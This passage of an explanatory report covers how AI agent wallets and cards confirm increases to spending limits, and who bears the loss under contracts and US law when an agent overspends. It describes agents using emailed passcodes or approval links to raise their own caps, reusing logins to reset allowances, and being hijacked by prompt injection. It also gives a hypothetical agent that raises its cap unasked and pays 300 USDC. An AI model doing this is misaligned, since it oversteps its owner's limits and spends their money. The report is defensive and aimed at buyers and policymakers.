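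Circle described inbox access in similar terms before it added its warning. Coinbase may have revised its guide since July. By December, Coinbase was telling agents that connect to Coinbase for Agents never to ask for passwords or one-time codes in chat. But that instruction is for a different product, and it does not prohibit an agent from using a code it can already see in the inbox.

The July guide covers only signing in and doesn't describe using the code to approve a higher limit. Coinbase's use of emailed login codes therefore doesn't show that its agents could raise their limits as Circle's did.

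The login could still matter because Coinbase sets one of the caps per session. If each new login starts a session with a fresh allowance, an agent that can log itself in could keep spending without changing the limit. At 20 USDC a session, it would need 25 sessions to spend 500 USDC. The login guide does not explain whether sessions work this way, so a prospective customer would need to ask Coinbase.

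The command-line tool can also open a wallet window on the computer where it runs. If owners set their limits in that window, the protection depends on the agent being unable to click there. An agent that can only run commands probably can't click there, but one that can control the screen might.

### MetaMask's approval requests

Most MetaMask Agent Wallet owners use a "server wallet", whose keys MetaMask keeps in protected hardware. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, the wallet service may simulate a transaction, scan it for threats and compare it with the owner's policy before signing. If the transaction breaks the policy, the service holds it until the owner responds.

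MetaMask's policy includes a limit on the total value that can leave the wallet in any 24 hours. MetaMask immediately applies any change that tightens the policy, but requires the owner's approval for changes that loosen it. An owner worried about an agent can therefore cut its limit without waiting, which owners of Circle wallets cannot do.

Owners who signed in by scanning a QR code with MetaMask's phone app approve requests in the app. Those who signed in with Google or an email address get a message with a link they open to approve or reject the request, according to MetaMask's *Quickstart*.

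An agent with access to that inbox could find the link. Whether it could use the link depends on what MetaMask requires next, such as the owner signing in again. The quickstart mentions no further check and has no warning about agents that can read the owner's email. The email option therefore looks weaker than the phone app, but the quickstart does not establish that an agent could approve its own request.

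Owners who sign in by email also receive a login code, which MetaMask says is only for signing in. But both messages go to the same inbox, as Circle's two passcodes do.

Each way of signing in leads to a different wallet, so an owner who starts with email and later wants to approve requests by phone will get a new wallet address and have to move the money there. MetaMask recommends the QR code to people who already use its phone app and want to approve requests there, but it does not mention inbox access as a reason to choose it.

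### What MetaMask's owners approve

The June version of MetaMask's *Quickstart* described the approval email as a link with transaction details. MetaMask's tool can also attach a plain-language summary to a transaction to show the owner what they are approving. But the summary is written by whoever runs the command, which will usually be the agent. An owner should rely on the amount and address that MetaMask itself displays, since the agent's summary may be wrong or omit something important.

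The command for changing the policy has no option for a summary. MetaMask does not describe what the owner sees when approving a higher limit, so it is unclear whether the request shows the old limit beside the new one.

According to MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, the wallet prompts the owner to set a new limit whenever a transaction would exceed the current one. For example, if the limit is $20 and the agent has spent $15 in the past day, the owner would need to raise the limit to at least $25 before the agent could spend another $10.

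Asking the owner for a new limit while a purchase is waiting saves a trip to the settings, but an owner who is tired of interruptions may enter 500, which covers the current purchase and removes most of the protection for later ones. Coinbase for Agents refuses an order over the limit, so the owner has to decide separately to raise it, which is less convenient but probably safer.

A single approval can also remove the limit altogether. MetaMask offers two modes. Guard Mode enforces the 24-hour limit and the owner's allowlists, while Beast Mode drops both and requires approval only for transactions that look malicious or risky. Switching to Beast Mode requires the owner's approval, but an owner who doesn't know what the name means could agree without realizing that the agent can now spend the whole balance. MetaMask recommends Guard Mode to most users and makes it the default when nobody is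 there to choose.

The 24-hour limit is stricter than it looks for trading because MetaMask counts each swap. If an agent swaps 10 USDC for ether and then swaps the ether for another token, MetaMask counts 20 dollars, although the wallet still holds about 10 dollars' worth. The limit is looser for some other uses because MetaMask does not count certain signatures that let somebody else move tokens later. When MetaMask cannot simulate a transaction, it tells owners to rely on their allowlists. Owners who bring their own keys do not yet get policy-based approval, which MetaMask labels "coming soon".

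### Approving each payment or task

Some products ask the owner to approve every payment, so there is no standing allowance for an agent to increase. Coinbase's *Wallet MCP*, for example, connects an AI assistant to the owner's Coinbase Wallet. The assistant prepares a transaction and gives the owner a link to review and sign it in Coinbase Wallet.

Coinbase acknowledges that the arrangement currently works best for larger purchases, because each paid request needs an approval and a signature.

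Cobo asks for approval once per task. To take on a task, an agent submits what Cobo calls a pact, and the owner sees the purpose and plan before agreeing. Cobo says that once the owner has paired the wallet with the Cobo app, the agent cannot change its own rules or approve its own requests.

Cobo's *Review and approve pacts* states that before pairing, the agent owns the wallet and its pacts take effect automatically. An owner who delays pairing therefore has no approval step until then, even though the product has a good one after pairing.

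Fireblocks, which provides crypto wallets to companies, has the agent ask for a signature on each payment. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* states that "The agent enforces no spending limit of its own." The customer's finance team uses Fireblocks to set the purchase limit, budget, approved suppliers and an approval step for large amounts.

Amazon's payment service for agents follows the same principle. HKU SPACE's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* argues that spending limits belong outside the model, because a model may wrongly treat a response as permission to spend, or may repeat a payment after an unexpected retry. The companies therefore largely agree on how to check a payment but differ much more on how to check a change to the limit.

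### Cards

The bank or company that issued a card can decline a purchase when the shop asks for authorization. The agent does not take part in that decision, so a card limit can reliably prevent overspending.

Who can raise a card's spending limit depends on who has access to the card account. Stripe's Issuing service, for example, lets a business create cards and set their spending limits through a website or its own software. An agent that has only the card details cannot change the limit. If the business also gives the agent a key that allows it to edit cards, the agent could raise its own limit without reading any email. A business that uses such cards should therefore not give the spending agent permission to edit them.

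Visa and Mastercard introduced programmes in 2025 that let an agent pay with a token instead of the card number. A token can limit where and how the agent uses the card, and the bank can cancel it without replacing the card. But the cardholder still needs a safe way to change what the token allows. If the bank confirms the change with a code sent to an inbox the agent can read, the card has the same weakness as Circle's wallet.

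Mastercard's public advice on agent security does not discuss how a cardholder should approve a higher limit. In *Before the music stops*, Mastercard executives Ohanian and Fanning (2026) recommend removing malicious text before an agent reads it, limiting the systems and data it can use, and auditing what it has done. Limiting access could include the inbox. They also argue for common standards, on the grounds that uneven security measures across the industry won't solve the problem. A shared rule for approving higher limits would be a good candidate for such a standard.

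### Google's signed mandates

PaymentsJournal's *Coinbase Unveils Agentic Wallets to Power Autonomous AI Spending and Investing* describes the protocols from Google and Visa as a shared language for shops, payment companies, consumers and agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol deals most directly with proving what a person agreed to.

As announced in September 2025, Google's Agent Payments Protocol used mandates, which are digitally signed records of a user's instructions. A user who is present at checkout signs a mandate for the specific basket and price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs a mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. Shops and payment companies can check the signature and detect any later changes.

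Under this system, an agent with a mandate to spend up to 20 dollars could not raise the limit to 500, because the signature would no longer match. The user would have to sign a new mandate.

As with any signed approval, this works only if the agent cannot use the owner's signing key. A company's support for the protocol therefore doesn't guarantee that its approval step is secure. The owner also needs to know where the wallet or bank keeps the key and what a person must do before it signs.

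### What to ask before choosing a product

A buyer can learn most of what matters from a few questions:

- Can the agent request a higher limit with the same tools it uses to pay? If so, what stops the request from taking effect?
- Where does the approval arrive, and can the agent read or click anything there? The answer should cover email, the settings page in a signed-in browser, and the procedure for replacing a lost phone.
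- Does the approval screen show the old and new limits, or the amount and recipient of a payment? Who supplies that information, the provider or the agent?
- What limit applies before the owner sets one, and which kinds of payment does it leave out?
- Can the agent get around the limit without raising it, for example by starting a new session or moving money from another account?
- Is there a mode or an unfinished set-up step that switches the limit off?

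Documentation will not answer all of these questions, so the owner could test the product with a small amount first. One test is to put 5 dollars in the wallet, set a limit of 1 dollar and then raise it to 2, noting every message and screen. If the owner can make the whole change from the agent's computer and the accounts connected to it, the owner should not rely on the limit. It would be safer to choose another approval method or keep the balance small.

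## Who bears the loss when an agent overspends

Whoever bears a loss has the stronger reason to prevent it. If Circle had to refund owners whose agents raised their own spending caps, it would have a strong financial reason to replace emailed approval codes. Circle would still have a reputation to protect if owners bore the loss, but it would lose little by leaving the precautions to them.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes similar pressure on the companies that supply agents. When an agent buys the wrong thing, the user may return it or ask the bank for a chargeback, which reverses a card payment. Sellers and banks can refuse requests from an agent that causes too many returns or chargebacks, so its supplier has good reason to reduce errors. Suppliers face less of this pressure when agents pay in USDC, because nobody can charge back a settled payment.

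Circle's president, Tarbert (2026), distinguishes the technical finality of a payment from its legal finality in *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System*, his written testimony to Congress in September. He explains that commercial law, contracts and other rules still determine who bears a loss, even when a payment is technically final. A law could therefore require Circle or a bank to compensate an owner out of its own money.

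### A payment of 300 USDC

Suppose a US consumer uses an agent wallet for personal purchases. The wallet holds 500 USDC and has a monthly spending cap of 80 USDC. To finish a task, the agent decides to buy a year's subscription to a research service for 300 USDC. Without asking the owner, it uses a passcode from their inbox to raise the cap, then pays. The owner would receive the subscription unless the supplier was a fraudster.

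A genuine supplier can probably keep the money even if the owner asks for a refund, because it could not see the owner's cap and delivered what the agent ordered. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for US retail banks, notes that most states have adopted a model law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions.

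A fraudster has no right to the money, but the owner would have to find them to get it back. Most owners would probably turn to Circle instead.

### What Circle's terms say

Circle's terms for agent wallets, dated 11 May 2026, put the loss on the owner. The owner is responsible for an agent that uses access the owner "provided or enabled", even without specific instructions, and for every transaction through the wallet, "whether or not authorized by you". Under the contract, the owner therefore bears the loss from the 300 USDC payment whether or not they agreed to it, and Circle does not have to prove that they did.

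The terms also make the owner responsible if someone takes control of the agent through prompt injection. Circle accepts no duty to detect abnormal behavior. It prohibits owners from letting an AI system use their credentials without adequate controls against unintended transactions, so Circle could argue that an owner who connected the inbox had broken the agreement.

If Circle is liable, the terms limit its total liability to $250. That is most of the 300 USDC in this example, but only a twentieth of the 5,000 USDC monthly cap in Circle's October example. The limit applies only as far as the law permits, so any consumer right that a contract cannot remove would override it.

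An owner who wants to challenge Circle must first try to negotiate for 60 days. After that, the terms send most disputes to a single arbitrator, normally in New York, and the party that starts the case pays the filing fee. The owner can use a small claims court instead, which seems more realistic for a 300 USDC claim. The terms prohibit class actions, so owners with the same complaint could not combine their claims. New customers have 30 days to opt out of the arbitration clause.

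Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims against the providers of AI agents, given the cost and the contract clauses that bar class actions. The same obstacles would discourage owners from suing Circle.

Circle has a fair argument for refusing to promise refunds. A dishonest owner could have an agent send 300 USDC to another wallet the owner controls, then claim that the agent acted alone, and the emailed code would not disprove that claim. Approval on a separate device would give Circle better evidence against false claims.

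### Whether the owner authorized the payment

Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, gives consumers stronger rights than Circle's contract does. It protects people who use debit cards or make other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. It may not cover Circle's wallets, and even if it did, an owner whose agent overspent could have trouble using it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforces the regulation. Under its *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit. An owner who received the research subscription would struggle to show they received no benefit, although they could argue that a subscription they never wanted was worthless to them. An owner who paid a fraudster clearly received nothing.

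Authority is the harder problem because the definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account. An official comment applies this exclusion to a family member or co-worker who spends more than the consumer allowed. The consumer is "fully liable" for those transfers until they tell the financial institution that the person no longer has permission.

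An agent that overspends looks a lot like a co-worker who exceeds their authority. The owner gave the agent access to the wallet to make payments, and it paid too much. On this reading, the owner bears the loss even if the money went to a fraudster.

The owner's best reply is that they gave the agent access to only 80 USDC a month. Raising the cap required a separate passcode, and connecting an inbox so that an agent can sort mail is not the same as handing over that code. This distinction is reasonable but does not appear in the comment, so a court would have to decide whether bypassing a technical limit differs from ignoring an instruction.

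It is also unclear whether an AI agent can be the "person" who initiates a transfer. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. Circle's terms call the agent a tool, which suggests that the owner initiated the payment and therefore cannot call it unauthorized. If the law instead treats the agent like a person, the comment about co-workers would count against the owner's claim. Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells chargeback services, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November.

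Commentators disagree about whether consumers or banks should worry. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that the regulation as written would leave consumers unable to dispute purchases by agents, wherever the mistake occurred. The Center wants the CFPB to clarify that people who authorize an agent keep some right to have errors corrected. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns instead that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under the same rules. The official comment favors the Center's reading when an agent simply spends too much. Banks have more reason to worry about criminals who take over an agent's access than about overspending.

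The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat victims of theft much more favorably. A transfer is unauthorized if a hacker steals a consumer's account details and uses them to send a payment, even if the hacker tricked the consumer into revealing a confirmation code. So if a fraudster stole the agent's login session and sent the 300 USDC directly, the owner would have a strong claim, provided the regulation covers the wallet.

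Prompt injection is harder to classify. The fraudster writes the text that causes the payment but never uses the wallet. The owner could argue that the fraudster gained access by deception, and the provider could answer that the agent paid using access the owner had given it. The CFPB's answers on stolen access date from 2021 and do not mention cases where someone deceives software.

### Proof and recovery under Regulation E

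If the owner disputes a transfer, the financial institution has to prove that the transfer was authorized. That could be hard for Circle, because its records would not show who entered the passcode. But Circle might need to prove only that the owner gave the agent access to the wallet, which would be much easier.

The institution must also investigate promptly and reasonably. The CFPB found that one institution had failed to do so when it rejected disputes just because the consumers had bought from the same merchant before. That finding could help an owner whose agent regularly pays the same supplier.

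If the transfer was unauthorized and the owner reported it within two days of discovering it, the owner would bear at most $50 and recover about $250 of the payment. The limit rises to $500 if the owner reports it later but within 60 days. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an institution cannot charge the consumer these amounts unless it previously disclosed the liability rules, its business days, and where to report a problem.

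Telling the institution that the agent no longer has permission would also protect the owner against later payments, because further transfers by the agent could then count as unauthorized. Circle's terms, by contrast, leave the owner responsible for anything the agent spends until its access ends.

### Whether Regulation E covers the wallet

Circle's strongest argument against coverage is that it does not hold the owner's money. The regulation covers accounts that a financial institution holds "directly or indirectly". Circle says that owners keep custody, and it denies any custodial relationship in its terms.

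An owner could reply that Circle holds the account indirectly, since every payment under the spending policy must go through Circle. The regulation also treats a company as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. And an agent wallet works much like a prepaid account, which the regulation also covers, because the owner loads it with money to pay many unrelated sellers. These arguments are plausible, but they do not settle whether the wallet is an account or whether USDC counts as "funds".

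The CFPB tried to answer part of this question in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *CFPB Proposes Rule Expand Regulation E Crypto and Gaming Accounts* describes a proposed interpretation that would have covered crypto wallets used to buy things or pay other people, including in stablecoins. The CFPB withdrew the proposal on 15 May 2025. Orrick's *CFPB withdraws EFT interpretive rule* (2025) reports that the CFPB said further work did not fit its current "needs, priorities, or objectives".

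The withdrawal removed an interpretation that would have helped owners, but it did not establish that the law excludes stablecoins. In January 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association still treated it as an open question whether the regulation applies to crypto payments.

Many of Circle's customers may have no claim even if the answer is yes. The regulation covers accounts set up mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so a developer who uses an agent wallet for business would probably not be covered.

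### If the agent had used a card

Under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, a credit cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, and the card issuer has to prove that the use was authorized. But a payment counts as authorized if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone may use the card. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* suggests that apparent authority arguably covers an agent that goes beyond what its owner allowed.

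A cardholder can also dispute some charges whether or not the agent had authority to make them. According to Mondaq, the Truth in Lending Act lets consumers dispute charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. An owner whose agent paid a fraudster by credit card could therefore dispute the charge because nothing arrived, without proving that the agent acted alone.

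The Consumer Bankers Association says the major card networks have also adopted zero-liability policies for unauthorized payments and procedures for other disputes, including failure to deliver. Merchants help pay for these protections through card fees. A stablecoin payment may cost the merchant less partly because nobody has promised the buyer a refund.

The likely results for the 300-dollar payment are as follows. The two card columns assume a personal card and a prompt report.

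| What happened | Circle wallet, under its terms | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent overspent at a genuine supplier | Owner bears 300 | Owner probably bears 300 | Owner probably bears 300, unless the service was not as agreed |
| The agent paid a fraudster | Owner bears 300 | Unsettled under Regulation E; network rules may allow a dispute | Owner can dispute non-delivery |
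| A thief stole the agent's access and made the payment | Owner bears 300 | Owner bears at most 50, or nothing under network rules | Owner bears at most 50, or nothing under network rules |

A chargeback on an agent's bad purchase shifts the cost from the cardholder to someone else. In *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), Davis Wright Tremaine expects consumers to seek chargebacks when an agent books the wrong hotel or buys the wrong bag, which would create costs for banks and merchants. A merchant that filled the order correctly could reasonably object to paying for the agent's mistake.

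Funding the wallet with a card would probably not extend these protections to the agent's payments. Under Circle's terms, the owner buys the USDC from an outside company. If that company delivers the USDC, it has done what it promised, even if the agent then sends the money to a fraudster.

### Whether a warning shifts the loss

The contract already puts the loss on the owner, so Circle's warning against giving agents unrestricted email access has little effect on who bears it. The warning could matter more if the owner relied on a law that the contract cannot override.

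The case for shifting responsibility to the owner is that the owner knew about the risk and could have removed it. If an owner sued Circle for negligence, Circle could argue that the owner had caused the loss by ignoring clear advice. That argument would be more persuasive if Circle could show that the owner had seen the warning.

Under Regulation E, by contrast, the CFPB says a consumer's negligence cannot increase their liability for an unauthorized transfer. Its example is someone who writes a PIN on their debit card, which most banks tell customers never to do. If the regulation covered the wallet, the same rule would seem to protect an owner who ignored Circle's warning. Circle could not change this by adding the warning to its terms, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act prevents a contract from waiving the consumer's rights.

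However, the warning might affect whether the transfer was unauthorized. Circle could argue that an owner who knew the inbox contained the passcodes, and connected it anyway, had given them to the agent. The owner could answer that writing a PIN on a card does not give it to whoever finds the card. The owner's argument seems stronger when a thief breaks into the inbox than when the owner deliberately let an agent use both the inbox and the wallet. No CFPB guidance appears to settle the point.

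Circle's warning could also be evidence against the company, because it shows that Circle knew an agent could use the codes. An owner could ask why Circle kept accepting them. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices by most companies other than banks, and participants at the bankers' symposium thought that undisclosed limits on an agent payment tool could break such rules. The warning helps Circle's defense because it discloses the weakness, although not on the page about spending limits.

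According to Chargeflow, the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said on 25 September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies against using agents to shield themselves from blame. His remarks did not create a rule, and he did not say how the commission would treat a wallet provider that had published a warning.

### The discussion in Congress

Lawmakers had raised the question of unauthorized payments before Circle received the researchers' report. At a House hearing on payments on 24 June, Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether the law was ready for "what happens when a payment goes off the rails" because of an agent. Foster's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) records that Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, agreed that Congress and regulators should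 consider the question carefully. She did not propose who should pay.

Tarbert appeared before the same committee on 2 September, 20 days before Breckenridge and colleagues told Circle about the problem. The House Financial Services Committee's memo for the hearing, *Strengthening the American Economy* (2026), also lists witnesses from the Florida Bankers Association and the New York Stock Exchange. The hearing covered the economy broadly, including agent payments.

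In his written testimony, Tarbert said that software agents can make payments within "human-defined mandates, spending limits, and compliance controls". He added that agent payments do not and should not remove the need for human accountability or supervision. Circle's terms follow this principle by making the owner accountable.

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* reports that Rep. Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, asked whether the smart contracts that could govern payments between agents needed more work. Tarbert said "Absolutely" and that the industry was in the "early innings". Foster argued that every agent operating in finance needs a legally traceable person behind it.

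Traceable identity would help an owner pursue a fraudster, but it would not resolve a dispute with Circle over the raised cap. Circle would already know whose wallet the money came from, and the dispute would be about whether the owner had agreed to the higher cap.

Tarbert also called the GENIUS Act, the 2025 US law on stablecoins, "absolutely critical" to agent payments. His testimony lists full reserves, redemption at face value and compliance with sanctions among its main requirements. These protect USDC holders if the issuer gets into trouble, but they do not refund a holder whose agent has sent the USDC to someone else.

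### Proposals for reimbursement

The Consumer Bankers Association thinks private rules may be more realistic than new laws in the short term. Its January white paper suggests that developers, merchants, banks and others could agree on rules for agent payments, much as card networks did for cards. The suggestion came out of its symposium, and the association does not offer a finished set of rules. Its members are banks, which would benefit if AI companies took on some of the cost of disputes.

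A group from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller companies, Virtuals Protocol and T54 Labs, published a more detailed proposal, the Agentic Risk Standard, on 8 April. Lichtenberg (2026) describes it in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* The standard would hold an AI service's fee in escrow until the service had done the job. A service that needed access to a customer's money would also have to post collateral, and an underwriter could charge a premium and promise to reimburse the customer if the agent failed.

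The standard seems to fit hired agents better than agents that people run themselves. If the owner runs the agent, there may be no separate service to post the collateral, which leaves underwriting as the main protection. The policy would also need to define failure. An underwriter might cover 300 USDC paid to a fraudster but not the same amount paid for a working subscription.

The researchers have released the standard as open-source software, but T54's founder, Chandler Fang, describes the paper as a first step toward a high-level framework. The researchers expect pricing to be the main difficulty. If one wallet in a hundred lost 300 USDC each year, the underwriter would need 3 USDC a year from every owner just to cover the losses. Nobody seems to know the real loss rate, and the tests on ten models did not measure it.

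An underwriter would want to know whether the agent could approve increases to its own spending limit. It might charge more for a wallet that used emailed codes, or refuse to insure it if the agent could read the inbox. Circle would then have a commercial reason to offer separate-device approval, even if the law still left the loss with the owner.
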